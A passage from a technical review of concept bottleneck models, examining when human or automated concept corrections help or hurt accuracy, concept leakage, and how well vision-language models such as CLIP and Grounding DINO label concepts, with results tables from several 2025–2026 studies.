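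Skirzyński and colleagues tested nearly this case by requiring the weight on knees to be zero or positive. Since the true weight is negative, training set it to zero. The restricted model was more accurate before any corrections. Correcting every concept improved it by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model, so it ended up less accurate. Choosing between the models only by their accuracy without corrections would therefore give the wrong model for a setting where an expert can see the knees. Sequential training might have a similar effect, because the label predictor would learn from the unreliable knee predictions and give them little weight.

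### A concept missing from the list

In practice, people don't know the labelling rule and have to list concepts based on the examples they have. To simulate this, Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on robots with six kinds of foot and tested them on robots with ten. The incomplete list had one concept for each of the six kinds in the training data, instead of a single concept for pointy or flat feet. With this list, the standard model's accuracy was 77.6% before corrections and 85.7% after someone supplied the true value of every concept, still below the ordinary network's 88%.

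All six foot concepts are false for a robot with an unfamiliar kind of foot, so even perfect corrections can't indicate whether its feet are pointy. The corrected model was right on 77% of these robots, which made up 40% of the test set, and on 92% of the rest.

Concept embedding models can pass extra information to the label predictor, but this did not make up for the missing concept when robots had unfamiliar feet. The embeddings of these robots did contain the information, since a classifier trained on them could tell pointy from flat feet with 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The label predictor had learned to use this information only for familiar feet. With the incomplete list of concepts, none of the four kinds of concept model that Skirzyński and colleagues tested beat the ordinary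 network.

A correction can also fail because the model barely distinguishes "present" from "absent". One of the four designs, a probabilistic concept bottleneck model, learns a vector for each of these two values by matching the vectors to its concept detector. A correction replaces the concept with one of these vectors. If the detector can't recognise knees, the two vectors end up almost identical, and the correction hardly changes the label predictor's input.

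This matters most when one class is rare. With a different labelling rule that made 87.5% of robots Glorps, the probabilistic model labelled every robot a Glorp, and giving it the true values of a few concepts rarely changed its answer. Correcting all the concepts raised the standard model's accuracy from 83.9% to 97.3%.

### Who supplies the corrections?

The simulated expert was right 80% of the time on every concept, and the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was right about 80% of the time on average. Yet across the two human-labelled concept lists, the standard model recovered 42% of the possible gain with the expert's corrections and only 11% with the language model's. The language model's corrections slightly reduced accuracy with the right concept list and improved it with the incomplete one.

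The language model's mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it was right only half the time. Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed that this explained the difference by swapping only the knee answers between the two sources. The table gives the results with the right concept list and at most one correction per robot.

| Source of corrections | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expert | 88.6% |
| Language model | 83.9% |
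| Language model, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% |
| Expert, with the language model's answers on knees | 84.0% |

Swapping any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. An average accuracy of 80% is therefore little help in choosing who should make corrections, because the corrector needs to be accurate on the concepts that the model gets wrong. Flash-Lite is a small, old model, so a current language model might do better on knees, but it could do badly on a different concept without its average accuracy showing it.

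More corrections can make the final prediction less accurate. Accuracy fell from 88.6% when the expert made at most one correction per robot to 86.0% when the expert reviewed every concept. An 80% accurate expert is much better than a coin toss for knees, but makes mistakes on concepts that the detectors had probably predicted correctly.

### Corrections when the labels are automatic

Skirzyński and colleagues also trained models without human concept labels. They used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to label the robots. Replacing these models' predicted concepts with the true values made their final predictions much less accurate.

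| Concepts | No corrections | All concepts corrected with true values |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

Corrections lowered accuracy even when they left the model's concept predictions unchanged. Skirzyński and colleagues found this when testing whether wrong labels from CLIP had taught the label predictor the wrong meaning for each concept. They repeated the corrections using the model's own answers. If the model had predicted "present", they set the concept to "present" by the percentile rule, which changed only the exact score. On the corrected robots, accuracy fell by 11.3 points for the list labelled by CLIP, compared with 14.7 points when they used true values. For the other two lists, accuracy fell by the same amount with the model's own answers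 as with true values, 7.8 and 5.2 points.

Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the label predictor was using leaked information in the exact scores. The test supports this, but part of the drop could have occurred because the percentile rule sets several scores to extreme values at once, and such combinations may never have appeared in training.

Even with good labels, the replacement itself can lower accuracy. In a concept embedding model with human labels and the right concept list, inserting the model's own answers lowered accuracy on the corrected robots by 16.4 points. Inserting the true values raised it by 18.0 points, which more than made up for the information that the correction removed.

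The same pattern appeared on real images. For photographs of skin lesions, perfect corrections raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% with clinicians' concept labels. With automatic labels, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image, and recovered to 68.8% only when every concept was corrected. On 25 bird species, the model with automatic labels was far more accurate before correction, at 84.8% compared with 39.6% for the model with human labels. Correcting every concept lowered accuracy to 44.5% with automatic labels and raised it to 70.6% with human labels. The bird result comes from a single training run, but the differences are very large.

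### When a true value makes the answer worse

Even without leakage, correcting one concept can make the final prediction wrong if two mistakes had cancelled out. In the dSprites task with the rule "a heart or a large object, but not both", suppose a model mistakes a small ellipse for a large heart. It answers "no", which happens to be right. Correcting only the shape turns the object into a large ellipse, and the answer changes to "yes". Correcting the size as well restores the right answer.

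Correcting the concepts for real images can raise accuracy overall while still spoiling many correct answers. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), editing the concepts present in each photograph raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds and from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On birds, the edits fixed 61% of the wrong answers but spoiled 10% of the right ones, which is about 14% and 8% of all the photographs. The paper also checked that the improvement depended on editing the right concepts, by randomly assigning the edits to the wrong ones.

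Some researchers train models specifically to reduce the harm from corrections. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, argue that this can produce a model that simply responds less to them. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the change in the loss on the final answer after a correction. They split its average into harm $H$ and useful gain $G$:

$$H = \mathbb{E}[\max(\Delta\ell, 0)], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[\max(-\Delta\ell, 0)].$$

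The average loss after correction is the original loss plus the harm $H$ minus the gain $G$. A model that ignores every correction has zero harm and zero gain. Harm can also look low because the uncorrected answers were already bad, which leaves less room for corrections to make them worse.

Lai and colleagues found both problems in practice. On breast ultrasound images, they compared a model trained for the average correction with one trained for the worst correction. Both started from the same uncorrected predictions. In all 21 comparisons, the second model had less harm, but its useful gain fell by more than its harm did. On bird photographs, they tested a penalty on harmful corrections with 80 sets of concepts. The penalty reduced harm in all 80 but also raised the loss in all 80, almost entirely because the predictions were worse before correction. A reduction in harm is therefore good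 evidence of better corrections only if researchers also report the gain and the final loss.

### Checking Sudoku boards

Corrections can also save human work, which Skirzyński and colleagues measured with their Sudoku generator. All 27 row, column and block concepts must hold, so a single mistaken one makes a valid board look invalid. If each concept is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance of getting a valid board wrong is

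$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^{27}.$$

This is 24% for $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 56% for $\varepsilon = 3\%$. The model is much less likely to misclassify an invalid board, because each one breaks at least two rules and the model would have to miss every broken rule. At $\varepsilon = 3\%$, this happens less than once in a thousand boards.

In the experiments, concept errors made a valid board look invalid on 10% of all test boards at the higher image resolution and 28% at the lower one. Half the boards were valid, so this is about 20% and 56% of the valid ones. At the measured concept error rates, the formula would give higher shares because it doesn't account for errors tending to cluster on the same boards.

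Skirzyński and colleagues let the model pass uncertain boards to a person and aimed for 99% accuracy on the boards it settled. The person could then check a few concepts instead of the whole board. They defined the work saved as the share of boards settled minus the average share of the 27 concepts that the person had to check. The table gives the results for the standard model.

| Concepts checked on each uncertain board | Settled, high resolution | Work saved, high resolution | Settled, low resolution | Work saved, low resolution |
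|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 79.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Up to 3 | 84.0% | 81.9% | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| All 27 | 88.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 66.6% |

An ordinary network could settle only 2.6% of boards at the higher resolution and 4.3% at the lower one. This is the clearest success for concept models in these experiments, but all the models trained on only 600 boards. An ordinary network might do better with more boards, since it has to learn the whole validity rule from a single label per board.

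At the higher resolution, having a person check all 27 concepts seemed to save less work than having them check fewer, though this result varied a lot between training runs. Many boards stayed uncertain even after every concept was known to be correct, because the label predictor, a logistic regression, gave boards with two broken rules an 89% probability of being valid.

A better solution is to write the rule by hand, since the rules for a valid Sudoku board are known. Correcting every concept would then guarantee the right answer. In another experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the training labels. A model with a handwritten rule was unaffected, while one with a learned label predictor lost about five points of accuracy and an ordinary network lost about twenty.

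Skirzyński and colleagues warn that their accuracies and savings may be too optimistic for real data, because the synthetic tasks are simpler. They expect a finding to carry over when a real task has the same underlying mechanism, such as checking that a form has every mandatory section, which also requires many conditions to hold at once. They tested only some of the mechanisms that affect concept models and don't consider a good score on their benchmarks evidence that a model is safe to use. The results on skin lesions and birds support this expectation for automatic labels, but they report no similar check on real documents.

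### Corrections by people

Simulated corrections assume that someone notices a wrong concept and changes it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people in two studies. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another told apart two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows, and people could switch a concept on or off by clicking it.

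| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, with corrections allowed | 83% | 83% |

Adding concepts and corrections to the model's answer made little difference, and none of the overall differences between the three groups that had help were statistically significant. Always accepting the model's answer would have been 80% accurate, and people who could correct the concepts did only about 3 points better.

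One reason is that people left most mistakes uncorrected. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%, perhaps because it is harder to agree on whether an email conveys time pressure than on whether a bird has a striped chest. About a third of the people who could make corrections never made any.

Without those people, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who received only the model's answer. People were also right more often on sparrows where they had changed at least one concept (88%) than on those where they hadn't (79%). These comparisons favour corrections, but the people who chose to make them may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it can't be the full explanation, because leaving out the same kind of people didn't raise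 accuracy on emails. This only partly answers the objection, since careful people may have had less of an advantage on emails, the more familiar task.

Experts don't necessarily benefit either. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin lesions and 104 other people to play Blackjack, most of them with help from a concept model. Being able to see and change concepts brought people's answers closer to the model's but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Only 14 of the dermatology group's 93 changes to concepts altered the model's diagnosis. Many of the changes were made to see how the model would respond, so a small effect on accuracy isn't surprising. With only 12 experts and no group working without the model, the study can't rule out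 a useful benefit for dermatologists.

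## Are concept labels supplied by vision-language models good enough?

Training a concept bottleneck model requires concept labels, which 3dshapes includes but most photographs lack. To grade ten concepts on 36,369 knee X-rays, for example, radiologists must make more than 360,000 judgements. Many researchers therefore get concept labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. They define each concept with a phrase, such as "red floor", and the model labels the images.

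Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe three ways to do this:

- **Scoring a phrase.** CLIP converts the image and the phrase into two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$. The label is their cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$.
- **Detecting an object.** Grounding DINO searches the image for whatever the phrase describes and returns boxes with confidence scores. The concept counts as present if any box scores above a threshold.
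- **Asking a question.** A model that can converse about images receives a question such as "Is there a red floor in this image?" The label is its answer, or the probability it gives to "yes".

### Labels for 3dshapes

Debole and colleagues tested all three methods in a 2025 study, published in a journal in 2026. For 3dshapes, they used 42 yes-or-no concepts, one for each hue, size and shape, but none for viewing angle. The table compares the supplied labels with the true values, averaged over the concepts.

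| Labelling model | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Scoring a phrase | 32% | 30% |
| Grounding DINO | Detecting an object | 18% | 64% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | Asking a question | 13% | 13% |

Exactly five of the 42 concepts are true of each image. Picking one hue for each surface, one size and one shape at random would give a precision and recall of about 12%, so LLaVA-Phi3's answers were hardly better than guesses. CLIP did better, but Debole and colleagues used some true labels to turn its scores into yes-or-no answers.

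The same models did much better on the bird photographs of CUB, where Grounding DINO had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%. The models must have seen colours and simple shapes before, so Debole and colleagues suspect that 3dshapes looks too unlike the photographs they learned from. The bird results may overstate the models' accuracy, because the template for LLaVA-Phi3's questions had a slot for the image's correct class, and a bird's species determines all its labels in the usual version of CUB.

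All three labelling models are old, with CLIP dating from 2021 and the other two from 2023 or 2024. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might label better, but point out that they cost more to run. Asking 42 separate questions about each of the 48,000 training images requires about two million answers, although five multiple-choice questions per image would cover the same concepts.

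### Right answers from wrong concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained concept bottleneck models on these labels to detect a red pill. LaBo feeds CLIP's scores directly into a linear label predictor, while LF-CBM first trains a concept predictor to reproduce them. VLG-CBM learns from Grounding DINO's labels, and a fourth model learns from LLaVA-Phi3's answers. The comparison model learns from the true labels.

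The first study reported concept AUCs of 0.17 to 0.31 for the four automatically labelled models. These are probably areas under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing would give about 0.12 rather than the usual 0.5. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.68 to 0.72 for three of the same models. The table uses these later AUCs and takes everything else from the first study.

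| Model | Source of labels | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | True values | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| LF-CBM | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Question-based model | LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54 | – | 0.14 | 0.20 |

LF-CBM performs almost as well on the task as the standard model, but its concepts are much worse. The bottom two models learned almost nothing about the task. Only one image in forty shows a red pill, so a model that always outputs "no" scores 0.49 if F1 is averaged over "yes" and "no", as in the later paper.

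The leakage score compares how well predicted and true concept values reveal the answer. Debole and colleagues ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they trained one linear classifier on the predicted values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on their true values. If the F1 scores of these classifiers are $F_\ell^{\text{pred}}$ and $F_\ell^{\text{true}}$, then

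$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(F_\ell^{\text{pred}} - F_\ell^{\text{true}},\, 0)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} (1 - F_\ell^{\text{true}})}.$$

The true floor hue, wall hue and object size are useless for finding red pills, but CLIP's scores for the same phrases do help. LaBo's score of 0.81 means that its predicted concepts closed 81% of the gap between the performance possible with the true values and perfect classification. VLG-CBM's low score doesn't show that it is good at preventing leakage, because its concepts barely predict the answer and so contain little information that could leak.

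For disentanglement, a random forest predicts the true concepts from the predicted ones. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of predicted concept $i$'s usefulness that goes towards predicting true concept $j$. The score for concept $i$ is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij} \log_k P_{ij},$$

which is 1 if the predicted concept is useful for only one true concept and 0 if it is equally useful for all of them. In the two CLIP-based models, the value for "green object" also varied with green and lime floors, green and lime walls, and lime objects. An even spread over those six concepts would give a score of 0.52. The models' average of 0.28 is what an even spread over about 15 concepts would give. CLIP's scores seem to register that there is green somewhere in the picture, but not which surface is green.

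### Do accurate concepts mean good concepts?

In Debole and colleagues' measurements of 75 trained models, more accurate concepts were usually purer. Concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with the oracle impurity score, for which lower is better. These results partly contradict the conclusion in their abstract that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated.

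A model can predict concepts accurately and still have leakage. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the standard model had the most accurate concepts of the five designs but a leakage score of 0.41. Leakage was instead correlated with task performance, at 0.64 overall and 0.97 on birds, though there was no such link on 3dshapes or CelebA. These correlations are less certain than they would be with 75 independent models, because the 75 models are five runs of each of five designs on three datasets.

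Task success was poor evidence of good concepts in this study. The same was true in the robot experiments of Skirzyński and colleagues, where corrections reduced the accuracy of automatically labelled models.

### Which concepts do these models label worst?

Debole and colleagues don't give label accuracy for each factor of 3dshapes, but their disentanglement results suggest that size is a weak point. They report that the CLIP-based models' concepts contain little information about shape, which they identify as concepts 30 to 38. In their own list, however, concepts 31 to 38 are the eight sizes, and the shapes come after them. Size is plausibly hard to label because the phrases range from "miniscule object" to "enormous object", and a picture of a single object doesn't show where "slightly big" ends and "big" begins.

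Larger models can also get size wrong. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) asked models to name the feature that sets one object apart from the rest. In one example, the object differed in size, but GPT-4o, Claude, NVLM-72B and Qwen2-VL-72B all answered "orientation". In another, it differed in orientation, and only Claude answered correctly. These are only two examples, and the models are now old.

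The best evidence on rotation comes from *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 vision-language models on photographs of household products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees. The study started with 100 objects and removed 27 whose symmetry made their orientation ambiguous, so this ambiguity, which affects squares in dSprites, can't explain the remaining errors. The table gives accuracy on the eight tasks for the best open model, the best model overall and five people.

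| Task | Guessing | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object rotated? | 50% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Is the rotation small, medium or large? | 33% | 40.7% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Is it below, equal to or above 90 degrees? | 33% | 37.0% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Exact angle, nine options | 11% | 24.7% | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Exact angle, no options | 11% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
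| Find the front, back, left or right view | 33% | 65.3% | 75.9% | 100% |
| Which of two pairs rotated further? | 33% | 48.6% | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Find the view after a given rotation | 25% | 32.8% | 37.5% | 87.2% |

Guessing is too low a baseline for the questions about angle. The nine possible angles, from 0 to 180 degrees, were equally common. A model that could detect only whether an object had rotated, and answered "90 degrees" whenever it had, would get the exact angle right 22.2% of the time. Four of the 12 models scored exactly that. This strategy would be right 44.4% of the time when the choices were small, medium or large, and only two of the 12 models did better.

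The models' answers support this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that at least 91.8% of the exact angles that three open models gave were 0, 90 or 180 degrees, which should be the answer only a third of the time. The share hardly changed when they removed the pictures. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, it was 68.9%.

Part of the problem is that the models don't use all the information they have. For each of the three open models, a linear classifier trained on the internal values from which the model produces its answer judged small, medium or large better than the model itself, by 17 to 19 points on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100. Wang and colleagues then trained a small decoder on other objects to read the approximate rotation from the early visual layers and pass it to the model as text. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on that task rose from 40.7% to 66.7%.

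These results don't transfer directly to dSprites, where a labeller would have to judge a flat shape's rotation from one picture. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) plots how DINOv3 and two successors of CLIP represent dSprites images, and finds that different factors vary in nearly perpendicular directions, which is some evidence that the information is available there too. People also label exact angles poorly, at 56.5%, so a measured or generated angle is better than a label from either a person or a model.

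### When wrong labels matter

Some label errors do much more damage than others. Schmalwasser and colleagues studied this in June 2026 with models that add a linear concept predictor to the internal values of an already trained network, which is left unchanged. They tested the models on images from Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They measured task accuracy twice, once with a learned label predictor and once with a fixed rule that gives the correct label whenever the concepts are correct.

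| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task, learned label predictor | Task, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% of them flipped | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, but on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures were visible in the learned label predictor's results. With Grounding DINO's labels, concept accuracy was 85%, but the fixed rule did barely better than guessing among 36 classes. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, which lowers accuracy only a little when most concepts are absent.

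Schmalwasser and colleagues explain why the flipped labels did so little harm. Let $\tilde{c}_k(x)$ be the supplied label for concept $k$, $c_k(x)$ the true one, and $a_j(x)$ the network's $j$-th internal value for image $x$. Training on the supplied labels leads to the same linear concept predictor as training on the true ones if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tilde{c}_k(x) - c_k(x)\right) a_j(x)\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every } j.$$

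Labelling errors cancel out if they are unrelated to what is in the picture, but if a labeller reports a boat whenever there is water, the concept predictor learns to detect water instead of boats.

Random flips don't strictly meet this condition, because they always change "present" to "absent" and "absent" to "present". With 25% of labels flipped, the average label is 0.75 for a present concept and 0.25 for an absent one. Both are still on the correct side of 0.5, which is probably why accuracy held up. But random flips can lower concept accuracy, as they clearly did on bird photographs in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

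The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were all correlated with the network's internal values. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labellers by this correlation, from weakest to strongest. Grounding DINO would then rank first (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), although its labels gave by far the worst result with the fixed rule. The ranking also requires true labels.

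Their check for concept predictors trained on a different set of images is more practical, because it needs no concept labels for the new images. It trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and the better the classifier does, the less the concept predictor can be trusted on the new set. This measure correlated with the actual loss of accuracy at above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on birds.

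Task accuracy doesn't show whether the concept labels are good, because even meaningless concepts can preserve the information in the network. If the network's internal values vary in only $m$ independent directions, $m$ random weighted sums of them are enough to recover the values exactly, just as $m$ independent equations determine $m$ unknowns. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks made of random sums were nearly as accurate as bottlenecks of the same size with named concepts. Tapli and colleagues got a similar result with random strings as concept names. They recommend a nonlinear step in the concept predictor so that task accuracy depends on the choice of concepts. This helps reveal when the concepts are irrelevant, but it doesn't make the labels correct.

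### Adding a few hundred human labels

If the network has the information but its labels are poor, a few human labels might be enough to extract it. *Concepts Worth Having* tests this with labels for 340 images, or 0.7% of the 3dshapes training set. Its method predicts the concepts of a new image from labelled images with similar CLIP or DINOv3 representations. A labelled image's influence falls with its distance $d$ from the new image, in proportion to $\exp(-d^2/2\rho^2)$, where the range $\rho$ is learned during training. The method also estimates its own uncertainty and uses this to choose which concepts people label next.

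| Model on 3dshapes | Concept F1 |
|---|---|
| Three models with automatic labels | 0.54–0.57 |
| Standard model, 340 labelled images | 0.77 |
| New method with DINOv3, 340 labelled images | 0.89 |
| New method with CLIP, 340 labelled images | 0.91 |
| Standard model, all 48,000 images labelled | 0.99 |

These scores average the F1 for "present" and "absent", so always predicting "absent" would give 0.47. The automatically labelled models score only slightly higher. The 0.91 comes from the same kind of network that confused floors, walls and objects when scoring phrases. CLIP's internal values therefore contain most of the information needed to predict the concepts, and matching those values to phrases loses much of it.

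The method also worked on photographs of skin lesions, where automatic labels were nearly useless (concept AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57). With 340 labelled images, it had a concept F1 of 0.66 or 0.67, about the same as a standard model trained on all 7,000.

None of these studies used a large vision-language model from 2026 to label concepts, so they can't show how good the current models' labels are. This would be easy to test on 3dshapes, because every true value is already known.
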